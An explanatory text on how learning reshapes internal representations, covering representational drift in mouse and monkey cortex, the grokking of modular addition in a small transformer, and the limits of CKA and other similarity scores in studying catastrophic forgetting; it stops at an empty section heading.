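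Within a day, the relation between a cell's activity and the task was mostly stable. Over weeks it changed substantially, and cells that had been most active at one place in the maze gradually became most active at another. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) reports that decoders, programs trained to read task information from the recordings, did worse on sessions further from the day they were trained on. The mice continued to perform almost perfectly. Neuroscientists call this gradual change in neural activity representational drift.

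One possible explanation is that the drift does not affect the part of the activity that the brain reads out. Suppose a readout adds the activity of two cells, and a total of 10 means "turn left". The cells might have activities of 8 and 2 one week and 3 and 7 a few weeks later, but the total is still 10. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* describes theoretical work on this idea, in which drift occurs in a "null coding space". The decoders' declining performance shows that drift did affect their readouts, but the brain may use a different one.

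The brain may also keep adjusting its readout. In *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, Micou and O'Leary (2026) found that drift in parietal and visual cortex does not behave like a random walk of many small, normally distributed steps. They showed that a readout can adapt more easily if drift consists of abrupt jumps in a few cells at a time, presumably because the readout can still rely on the other cells. If the brain does keep adjusting its readout, the mouse has to keep learning just to perform as well as before.

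Some of the measured drift may not be a change in encoding. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* attributes part of it to changes in the animal's behaviour and state, such as running and arousal. The 2026 work on perceptual sampling adds that animals may take in the same scene differently from one day to the next. Drift also varies between brain areas. According to *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex*, motor cortex represents learned movements fairly stably over several days, while representations of smells in another area drift constantly unless the animal encounters the smells often. We therefore shouldn't assume that monkey motor cortex drifts as much as mouse parietal cortex.

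### Judging learning from activity alone

An investigator who measures only how much neural activity has changed may miss learning or infer it where none occurred. During reassociation, a monkey can master a new mapping in an hour or two while its overall set of activity patterns stays much the same, so comparing the set before and after may suggest that it learned nothing. Individual cells in a mouse can change their activity over a month of repeating a familiar task, which may be mistaken for new learning.

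Comparing the relations among patterns, as the checklist suggests for re-encoding, partly solves the problem. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* reports earlier evidence that drift within a region is consistent with an orthogonal transformation, which rotates or reflects all the patterns together and preserves the distances between them.

But comparing the distances between patterns can also miss learning. Suppose a monkey's patterns for the eight directions are evenly spaced around a ring, and a new mapping rotates every cursor movement by 90 degrees. He can compensate by using the pattern for the direction a quarter turn away. The distances between the patterns for different directions then stay the same, even though he now uses a different pattern for every target. Sadtler and colleagues did not use simple rotations like this one.

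A change in activity can matter even when performance is stable. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) had monkeys use a familiar mapping, learn a new one, and then return to the first. The monkeys performed as well as before on the familiar mapping, but their activity had become more suitable for the new one. The researchers called this a "memory trace". They could identify it because they knew the new mapping and could calculate how well the activity would have worked with it. Without that information, the change might have looked like drift.

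An animal study therefore needs to compare changes during learning with changes over the same length of time without new learning. This is easier with artificial networks because their weights do not drift outside training. However, similarity scores for their activity do not show whether a change affects behaviour.

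## A network learning modular addition: from a stored table to a rule

An investigator can read every weight of a small artificial network, save copies of it throughout training, and remove any part of a copy to see what changes. Researchers have done this with a network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. They worked out the rule it had learned in enough detail to trace how the rule developed while the network still failed on sums it had not been trained on.

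### The task and the delay

Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is one full turn plus 37, so the answer is 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs to add. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so before training it has no information that 37 comes after 36.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on tables like this one. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, with half the equations in the training set. The network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. It took close to a million steps to do as well on the other half, with very little improvement before step 100,000. Power and colleagues called this late generalisation grokking. *From Approximation to Emergence*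 (2026) measures the delay as the ratio t_test/t_train, which is about 1,000 or more here.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. In a task of combining permutations, when the training set was 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing 1 percent of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 percent. With one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks did not generalise in the time allowed even when they trained on 95 percent of the table. A network with a perfect training score may therefore take a long time to learn a rule, or may never learn one.

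### The rule in the weights

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the pairs modulo 113. The network soon reached 100 percent accuracy on the training pairs, and its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 percent after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. The researchers then worked out how the trained network computes its answers.

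1. The embedding, which turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers, places the number a on a circle at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. It encodes the position by its sine and cosine. The frequency k is how many times the numbers go round the circle before they return to 0.
2. The next layers combine the positions of a and b into the position of their sum. They use the identities cos(wₖ(a+b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb) and sin(wₖ(a+b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb).
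3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(wₖ(a+b−c)) and adds up the results for all the frequencies in use. The answer with the highest total wins.

The key frequencies in this network were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50 and the candidate answer 37, a+b−c is 113, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency. Each cosine is therefore 1, and the total is 5 if the frequencies count equally. For the candidate 38, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which total about −2. A single frequency would barely separate some wrong answers from the correct one. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, but its total over all five frequencies is only 1.4.

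Sums of these cosines explained 95 percent of the variation in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network depended on these cosines by measuring the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Removing any one key frequency from the outputs raised the loss considerably. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered it by 70 percent, though from an already tiny value. Removing the ten directions of activity in the middle layer that carry the key frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 (ln 113) that would result from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

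The embedding also contained a sixth frequency, which the later layers hardly used, making it close to what the first section called an inert representation. A linear probe on the embedding would probably find this frequency as easily as the other five. Only the analysis of the later layers shows that it contributes little to the answers.

The finished network passes the tests for use and reach. It answers about 8,938 pairs that were not in its training set, most of which a table of the training pairs could not supply. Its reach is limited to new pairs of familiar numbers, and it has no input symbol for 113. To test for re-encoding, an investigator also has to know how the network handled the training pairs earlier.

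### Two losses that separate the table from the rule

Nanda and colleagues answered this with two progress measures, quantities that track a mechanism as it forms. A Fourier transform breaks the pattern of output scores for all pairs of numbers into waves. The rule produces a few waves at the key frequencies, while a table of unrelated entries should produce waves spread across all frequencies.

Restricted loss is the loss when only the rule's key frequencies and a constant remain, so it measures how well the network would do with the rule alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the network would do on those pairs without the rule. Both losses changed long before the test loss did.

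| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays low | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The training and test losses stayed flat for 8,000 epochs, but excluded loss rose during this time, which shows that the network's answers to the training sums depended increasingly on the key frequencies. The network was already getting these sums right, but how it computed them was changing. This is direct evidence that it re-encoded its knowledge and used the new encoding.

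The test loss stayed high because the network's output adds together the contributions of the rule and the stored answers. On a training pair, both raise the score of the correct answer. On a new pair, the stored answers add more or less arbitrary scores. Suppose the rule puts the correct answer 2 points ahead of a certain wrong one, but the stored answers give the wrong one 3 points. The network then answers incorrectly. If the stored answers' contribution shrinks to 1 point, the network answers correctly, although the rule has not changed. In Nanda and colleagues' network, weight decay, a training setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, shrank this contribution. The rule also improved during cleanup, since restricted loss kept falling, but the test loss seems to have dropped suddenly mostly because the stored answers were removed.

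*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applied the two losses to networks that learned other mathematical group operations. It found the same three phases but described them as partially overlapping, so the epochs in the table are best read as approximate.

The restricted loss also tests persistence, because it measures how well the network does the sums once the stored answers are removed. But further training can reverse the change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work by Varma and colleagues, who explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one computation. They predicted and then observed "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule loses it when trained further on too small a dataset.

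The main weakness of the two losses is that an investigator has to know the key frequencies to calculate them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the network. At epoch 5,000, nobody could have calculated the restricted loss without analysing a later copy or finding the frequencies some other way. Nanda and colleagues also said they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

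### How large the table is and how much a network can hold

Another way to distinguish a table from a rule is to compare their sizes. Storing one answer modulo 113 takes log₂ 113, or about 6.82 bits. The training set contains 30% of the 12,769 pairs, or about 3,831, so a table of its answers takes about 26,000 bits. A table of all the answers takes about 87,000 bits. The table grows with every pair added, while a program for addition modulo 113 stays the same length however many pairs it answers.

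This suggests that a network might adopt a rule because it has no room left for the table. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this room in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small language models on random strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no rule can shorten it. The number of bits a model has memorised from a string is 704 minus the number needed to encode the string using the model's predictions. As they added strings, the total memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (one weight of the network). This is a lower bound, because training may not find the best possible weights. Doubling the number of bits that store each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter,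 based on synthetic facts.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, memorisation of individual passages rose with the amount of text until it filled the model's capacity. With more text, memorisation declined and the models began to generalise. One explanation they mention is that a full model has to share information between passages to save space. They call this grokking too, but they were comparing training sets of different sizes, not observing a delay within one training run.

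Lack of space does not explain why the modular addition network moved from a stored table to a rule. Its dimensions give it about 227,000 parameters. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers trained to memorise random answers to modular problems. At that rate, the network could hold nearly 180,000 bits, about seven times what the table needs.

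Song and Ye also tested the idea directly, with modular division. If grokking began as soon as a model could hold the table, every larger model should have memorised first and generalised later. Instead, many models with ample room generalised without any delay. Song and Ye explain this as a race between two processes. They timed memorisation on random answers, where no rule exists, and found that it took approximately

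T = 12.07·e^(11.11f)

epochs, where f is the share of the model's capacity that the table would fill. When the table fills half the capacity, memorisation takes about 3,100 epochs, but it takes only about 37 when the table fills a tenth. Larger models therefore memorise the same data much faster. Their time to generalise falls less steeply, so beyond a certain size memorisation usually comes first and a delay appears. The size at which the two times crossed correlated with the size at which models consistently grokked, though with a systematic offset.

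Their equations also predicted that no size of model would consistently grok with primes above about 168. With the primes 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. One weakness is that a network may store some answers while it learns the rule, so the time it takes to generalise does not measure rule learning alone. But their results show that a network can learn a rule without first storing a complete table. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) gives another example from sparse parity, a task where the answer depends on whether an odd number of a few relevant bits are 1. The networks passed 95 percent accuracy on new cases and training cases at the same time.

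Counts of memorised bits also can't distinguish a network that stores a table from one that has learned the rule. Morris and colleagues separate memorisation from generalisation with a reference model that represents the general pattern in the data. They count information as "unintended memorization" only if the trained model encodes it in fewer bits than the reference does. If the reference can already add modulo 113, it needs no extra bits for any answer, so both networks score zero. If it instead assigns equal probability to all 113 answers, both score 6.82 bits for every training pair. The scores match because they depend only on the networks' answers, which are the same on the training pairs. To tell the networks apart, an investigator has to test new pairs or examine the weights.

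A system can also learn when its measured memorisation is zero. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applied this kind of measure to adapters, small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning changes while the original model stays fixed. With the largest set of random strings, the adapter for a model called Qwen2.5-0.5B did not store a measurable amount of any string. But random strings it had never trained on took about 840 bits to encode, down from 1,068, because the adapter had learned the overall statistics of random text.

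### Measuring the size of the network's solution

Under the principle of minimum description length, the best model minimises H(D|M) + C(M), where H(D|M) is the number of bits needed to describe the data with the model's help and C(M) is the number needed to describe the model itself. A 26,000-bit table gives all the training answers with no further description, but the total is still 26,000 bits, so the table saves nothing. If a program for the rule took 1,000 bits, the total would be 1,000. This measure can distinguish a table from a rule even when both give the same answers.

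Ideally, C(M) for a neural network would be its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces it, but no procedure can compute this in general. Compressing the weights gives an upper limit, but they contain a lot of random detail from the start of training that is hard to compress. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) first removed as much detail as they could by rounding the weights and replacing the weight matrices with simpler approximations. They accepted a simplified network only if its loss stayed within a set distance of the original's. They then compressed it with bzip2, an ordinary file compression program. The results were 30 to 40 times smaller than those of naive compression.

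They applied this to transformers learning four operations modulo 113. In networks that generalised, complexity rose during memorisation and then fell as they began to solve new problems. Networks trained without regularisation (pressure towards simpler weights) mostly stayed at high complexity and never generalised.

An advantage of this result is that nobody had to know the trigonometric rule to get it, but it depends on careful compression. Applying bzip2 directly to the weights gave an almost flat line, and rounding alone did not show the rise and fall in complexity in networks that learned addition and subtraction with ordinary weight decay. An investigator who finds no change in complexity may therefore have used a poor compressor. The main results also come from networks trained with a penalty that favours compressible weights, which may account for part of the fall.

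The compressed sizes are more useful for comparing copies of one network than as absolute figures. The formula DeMoss and colleagues used limits the error on new problems to the training error plus roughly √(K/2n), where K is the network's complexity and n is the number of training examples. For addition, they trained on 20 percent of the pairs, or about 2,554. With that many examples, the formula can limit the error to less than 100 percent only if K is below about 5,100 bits, less than a third of the 17,400 bits in a table of those answers. None of their networks compressed that far, although the regularised ones did generalise.

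In Nanda and colleagues' network, the table was still present while the rule was forming. If complexity also falls in that network, it would probably be highest while the network contains both, and the fall would mark the table's removal more than the rule's arrival. Excluded and restricted losses can distinguish these two events, which a single number for the whole network can't do.

The local learning coefficient is a related measure that does not require compression. It measures how precisely the weights have to be set to keep the loss low. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) gives the definition. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is below ε. As ε shrinks,

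V(ε) ≈ ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the coefficient and m is a correction that often equals 1. Suppose a network has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight can have any value, and the settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = ½. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the disc shrinks by a factor of 100 but the strip by only 10. The second network is simpler because someone describing it would need to specify only one weight precisely.

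If a rule constrains the weights less than a table does, λ should fall as a network groks. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects λ to description length by proving that, for large datasets, the overhead of a certain way of encoding the data depends on λ. In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026), Zhang, Shen and colleagues studied modular arithmetic using the theory behind λ together with causal, spectral and complexity measures. They concluded that grokking results from a spontaneous simplification of the network's internal structure.

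Researchers have to estimate λ by sampling weights near the trained ones, and the sampling needs tuning. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists the settings for five experiments, in which the sampler's learning rate ranged from 0.00001 to 0.003. The estimates are harder to check in larger networks. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared sampling methods on deep linear networks of up to about 100 million parameters. Mathematicians can calculate the correct λ for these networks, but nobody has the correct value for a language model.

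### Fixed features or changing ones

A network can fit its training data by re-weighting the features it had at the start, or it can change the features. Researchers call these lazy and rich training. In lazy training, the weights w stay close enough to their starting values w₀ that the network f is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀)

Here ∇f(w₀, x) lists how much the output for input x would change per small change in each weight. These lists act as the features, which stay fixed in lazy training. The network without a hidden layer that Saxe and colleagues studied is always lazy, because its output is a weighted sum of its inputs.

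The tangent kernel measures how similar these lists are for two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w, x)·∇f(w, x′)

The kernel K measures how strongly a small training step on x′ changes the output for x. A step on 99 + 51 hardly affects 100 + 50 in a network that learns each sum separately, but it should affect both in a network that encodes the two sums at the same place on the circle. Shuffling the units leaves K unchanged, so the kernel also avoids that problem from the checklist.

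To find out whether the features have changed, an investigator can compute K for the same inputs at two points in training. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) gives the usual distance between two kernels as

1 − ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖‖K₂‖)

where ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose there are two inputs. At first, training on either has no effect on the other, so K₁ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Later, training on either affects both equally, so K₂ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). The distance is 1 − 2/(√2 × 2), or about 0.29. If K₂ were simply three times K₁, the distance would be 0, because the network would be learning faster but in the same way.

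In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed that a grokking network first fits its data with its initial features (lazy training) and only later learns better ones. They expected this when the initial features suit the task badly, the network starts out lazy, and the training set is large enough to make the rule learnable but not so large that training and test performance improve together.

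Kumar and colleagues studied a network learning a quadratic function of D inputs. To generalise, a network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples, while one that changes its features needs on the order of D. For D = 100, that is about 10,000 against 100, leaving constants aside. With a training set between these sizes, a network can fit the examples using its old features but has to learn new ones to generalise.

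They tested the idea by multiplying the network's output by a constant, α. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features hardly move. Increasing α lengthened the delay in the quadratic task, and reducing it removed the delay. Changing the output scale also made grokking gradually disappear in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues used. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they controlled how lazy the training was.

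Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. But Kumar and colleagues, using a different network and loss, produced grokking in modular arithmetic without any weight decay, and the overall size of the weights rose during training. Power and colleagues' run of a million steps had no weight decay either. Weight decay can drive a network from a table to a rule, but evidently other things can too. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) argues that, in modular addition, the network first overfits while its kernel stays roughly constant, and that a very small amount of regularisation eventually leads it to change its features.

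Later measurements do not support a clean switch from lazy to rich at the moment of grokking. *Two Speeds of Learning* found that networks were already improving their representations and adjusting their readouts before test performance rose. It also cites measurements by Zheng and colleagues, in which the tangent kernel changed considerably before grokking began. This fits with Nanda and colleagues' network, where the rule was forming for thousands of epochs before the test loss dropped. A version of the lazy-to-rich account may still hold if the features begin to change early and test performance improves later.

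Delayed generalisation, or grokking, can occur without any change in features. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which only re-weights its inputs. A grokking curve is therefore no better evidence of reorganisation than the stage-like curves in children's learning.

A change in the tangent kernel, K, does not establish re-encoding either. K depends on all the weights, including the output weights. In a network with one hidden layer, the effect of changing a hidden unit's input weights is proportional to that unit's output weight. If only the output weights change, K changes even though the hidden layer encodes every item as before. Establishing re-encoding still requires examining the hidden layer itself.

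### When nobody knows the rule

The modular addition network is unusually easy to analyse because mathematicians already understood the task and the network solved it with a single circuit. Even so, Nanda and colleagues said the analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models would need automated methods or task-independent measures. For a model with a billion weights, even an exact tangent kernel for one output and a thousand inputs involves a thousand lists of a billion numbers each.

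*Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) uses a more general measure, which tracks the geometry of a network's output scores without using the rule. The measure changed before accuracy on new sums did, both in a two-layer network that learned addition modulo 37 and in a one-layer transformer. An investigator could use such a measure to decide when to save copies of a network for closer study, but it would not identify the new encoding or show that the answers depend on it.

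Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (*Omnigrok*, 2022) also induced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules. For most such tasks, nobody can write down the rule a successful network should learn, so there are no key frequencies to keep or remove. Investigators have to compare the network's internal states in more general ways and then test separately whether the differences matter.

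## An image classifier trained on a second task: what similarity scores show and miss

Researchers often compare a network's internal states before and after learning using a similarity score, which measures how alike two sets of states are. Catastrophic forgetting is a useful test of what these scores can show. Suppose an image classifier learns task A, then does badly on it after training on task B. The classifier may have lost the features that distinguished A's classes, or it may still have them in a form that its old readout cannot use.

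### What remains of the first task

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) split CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, into two tasks. In their main experiments, networks had to tell apart airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer in task A, and dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks in task B. Each network had a shared body and a separate head, or final readout, for each task. Training on B sends no error signal to A's head, so if accuracy on A falls, the likely cause is a change in the shared body.

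To find out how much information about A was left, they trained a new linear readout on the network's internal activity after task B.

| Accuracy on task A | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before task B | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| After task B, old head | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| After task B, new linear readout | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Untrained network, new linear readout | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

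In ResNet and VGG, the new readout recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. The last row is a control, a linear readout trained on the activations of a network with random weights. Such a readout can do fairly well because these networks have far more internal activations than an image has pixels. In VGG, the control did almost as well as the old head did after task B.

The new readout could use every stage of the network. After task B it relied less on the final stages and more on earlier ones, so the final stages had probably lost more than the table suggests.

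The new readout trains on images from task A, so it measures what can be learned from the network's features, whether or not the network learned them during task A. Features that separate ships from trucks in task B may also help to separate airplanes from automobiles. The untrained control does not address this, so a network trained only on B would be a better control.

Ramasesh and colleagues also ran a test without any new training on A. After the network had learned task B, they reset its upper layers to their values from the end of task A. Accuracy on A rose significantly, and by more than when they reset the lower layers instead. The old upper layers could evidently still use the output of the new lower layers.

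Some of the change in the higher layers may have been an accident of training, because B's head starts with random weights and the first errors it sends back to the body are fairly arbitrary. When the researchers trained the new head alone for up to five epochs before training the whole network, the network forgot less of A and learned B about as well.

A network can forget without changing its encoding. Ramasesh and colleagues analysed a simplified network with one head for both tasks. Its features g(x) stay fixed after task A, and only the readout weights change during task B. A training step on an image x′ from B changes the output for an image x from A in proportion to the overlap g(x)·g(x′). If g(x) = (1, 0) and g(x′) = (0.6, 0.8), a step that raises an output by 1 for x′ raises it by 0.6 for x. If there is no overlap, the outputs for A stay the same even though the readout has changed.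 If the two tasks are identical, training on B does not harm performance on A either. Forgetting should therefore be worst when the tasks are moderately similar, which is consistent with their experimental results.

### Linear CKA, layer by layer

To see where the encoding had changed, Ramasesh and colleagues used linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) had proposed for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let X hold a layer's activity before task B, with one row per image and one column per feature, and let Y hold its activity for the same images afterwards. After subtracting each column's mean,

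CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. (Ramasesh and colleagues print the formula with the norms in the denominator squared. This must be a slip, because a representation would then not generally score 1 against itself.)

Comparing relations among images gives the same number. Let K₁ = XXᵀ and K₂ = YYᵀ be the tables of inner products between the states for every pair of images. Then CKA is ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖‖K₂‖). This is one minus the kernel distance used for the modular addition network, applied here to hidden states. It is 1 if the two tables are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal.

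CKA stayed high in the lower layers and fell steeply in the upper ones, which looks like severe forgetting near the output. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* that the forgetting was less severe. They repeated the two-task experiment and trained a linear probe for task A on each block of layers, once before training on task B and once after. The CKA values below are from Ramasesh and colleagues.

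| ResNet block | Probe accuracy on A before B | After B | Change | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nearest the input) | 63.5% | 64.6% | +1.1 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 68.2% | 69.5% | +1.3 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 71.6% | 71.3% | −0.3 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 77.6% | 76.5% | −1.1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 80.1% | 79.0% | −1.1 | 0.31 |
| 5 (nearest the output) | 85.8% | 80.1% | −5.7 | 0.22 |

The network's own accuracy on A fell from about 85 to 63.6 percent, so most of its failure came from a readout that no longer fitted the features. Blocks 3 and 4 lost the same small amount, although CKA was 0.78 in one and 0.31 in the other. Block 3 of a VGG network had a CKA of 0.66 and lost 6.1 points, slightly more than ResNet's top block. CKA also doesn't show whether a change helps or hurts. The features in blocks 0 and 1 became a little more useful for A, but this appears in the score only as a small change.

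A CKA of 0.22 is still good evidence that the top block encodes A's images differently, because the score ignores simple rotations. But re-encoding is only one of the three criteria for reorganisation. The classifier's answers on A also got worse, and the new encoding has no demonstrated reach.

The gap between behaviour and features can be much larger. Davari, Asadi and colleagues trained another ResNet on ten tasks in a row, each with ten classes from the similar CIFAR-100 collection. Accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2 to 20.8 percent, but a probe of the final network reached 64.8 percent on that task. A network four times as wide ended with about the same accuracy (21.2 percent), but the probe reached 70.5 percent. Ramasesh and colleagues had looked only at accuracy when they concluded that width hardly affects forgetting.

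A probe trained on thousands of images may learn part of the task from scratch. Davari, Asadi and colleagues also tried a readout that uses only five images per class, 50 in all. It averages the representations of each class's five images and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. After the network had trained on all ten tasks, this readout reached 48.0 percent accuracy on the first. The comparison with 20.8 percent is loose, because they trained this network with a different loss, one that groups images of the same class together. But 50 images leave far less room for new learning, so this is better evidence that the features were already in the network.

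### A perfect score with a failed readout

Suppose training on B did nothing except rotate the features. The new activity is Y = XR, where R is a rotation, so RRᵀ is the identity. Then

YYᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

and CKA is exactly 1. *POUR* (2025), a paper on removing knowledge from networks, gives this short proof along with one for uniform scaling.

The old readout can still fail completely. Say a network places airplanes at (1, 0) and cats at (−1, 0), and its readout answers "airplane" if the first feature is positive. Rotating the features by a half turn puts the airplanes at (−1, 0) and the cats at (1, 0), so every answer is wrong. A quarter turn makes the first feature zero for every image, so the readout can't tell them apart. Davari, Asadi and colleagues similarly point out that if the features entering the readout are shuffled, the network has forgotten everything by the usual measure,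 but it has lost no knowledge about the images.

The problem also appears when researchers try to connect two networks. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) explains that CKA is a poor target for matching one network's activity to another's. Any rotation of the best match has the same score, but a trained network cannot use most of the rotated versions.

CKA ignores rotations, which is an advantage when checking whether information about A has been lost but a serious defect when checking whether the classifier still works.

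### Low scores with unchanged predictions

The opposite failure, a low similarity score for two networks that make the same predictions, is easy to construct. A network classifies images of 50 cats and 50 deer by the sign of its first feature, which is 1 for every cat and −1 for every deer. Its second feature is always zero. In a copy of this network, the second feature is t for one cat and zero for every other image. All 100 predictions stay the same, but CKA between the two networks is 0.71 for t = 10, 0.12 for t = 30 and 0.02 for t = 100. The formula squares the feature values, so one extreme image can outweigh the other 99.

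Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this kind of failure in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes how moving a single item can reduce the CKA of two identical representations almost to zero while the classes remain just as separable. Researchers could also choose the scores between several layers in advance and alter the representations to produce them, with almost no effect on behaviour.

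*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that, even without extreme images, CKA can approach zero for two networks that compute the same function, because they duplicate features. Suppose two networks both detect wheels and wings, and the two features are uncorrelated and equally strong. One network has k identical units for wheels and one for wings, and the other has the reverse. Each readout divides by k where necessary, so the two networks give identical answers. Their CKA is 2k/(k² + 1), which is 1 for k = 1 but 0.20 for k = 10.

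Noise can have a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that enough irrelevant noise in one of two otherwise identical representations lowers CKA to the order of √(k/P) or less, where k is the number of dimensions the original activity occupies and P is the number of inputs. With 4 dimensions and 400 inputs, that is about 0.1.

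These cases were built deliberately, and ordinary training may rarely produce anything so extreme. But researchers sometimes use low CKA as a sign that networks have learned usefully different things, and this does not always work. In the thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) used CKA to build ensembles, groups of networks meant to learn different features. These ensembles did substantially better on images than groups of networks that differed only at random, but he could not find a version of the method that did better with language models.

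### What other measures ignore

Every way of comparing representations treats some differences as irrelevant, and the choice decides what it can detect.

| Measure | How it compares two representations | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Compares the inner products between items | Shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scaling |
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | Ranks the distances between pairs of items and compares the rankings | Anything that keeps the distances in the same order |
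| Procrustes distance | Rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over | Rotations and reflections; also shifts and uniform scaling if the investigator removes them first |
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | Finds the combinations of features that correlate best | Any invertible linear transformation |
| Model stitching | Connects the front of one network to the end of another and tests the result | Anything the connecting layer can undo |

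None of these choices covers exactly the changes that leave a network's behaviour the same. In many networks, an engineer can multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing any of the network's answers. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, made changes of this kind to three large image classifiers. None of the eight similarity measures that returned a value rated the altered networks as exactly equivalent to the originals. Two versions of CCA would have, but Kornblith and colleagues had set them aside because they ignore every invertible linear transformation.

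Procrustes distance may be a little safer than CKA for classifiers. The 2023 survey reports one comparison in which Procrustes distance followed changes in behaviour more closely than CKA did, and another in which both did better than CCA.

Model stitching differs from the other measures because it tests whether a network can use the representation. For this classifier, an investigator would connect the lower layers from after task B to the upper layers and head saved after task A, keep both parts fixed, and train only a simple layer between them. If the combined network does well on A, the new representation still contains the information the old upper layers use, though in a different arrangement. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* found that stitches that work well can have low CKA.

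A successful stitch does not show that two networks solve a task in the same way. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) discuss earlier work that successfully stitched together networks relying on different visual cues. If every ship in the training images is grey, for example, the connecting layer can translate "grey" in one network into "ship-shaped" in the other. To address this, Athanasiadis and colleagues generate images that the first network represents almost exactly as it does the originals, even if the new images look quite different. They train the connecting layer on these images to reproduce the second network's responses. If the second network is sensitive to something the first ignores, the stitch should do worse on ordinary images.

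Another weakness of stitching, according to Grant (2025) in *Model Alignment Search*, is that a stitch may succeed by using activity that has no effect on the first network's own behaviour. Stitching also works in only one direction. Grant instead looks for parts of each network's activity that can be exchanged in both directions, then checks whether exchanging them changes behaviour as expected.

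### Too few images

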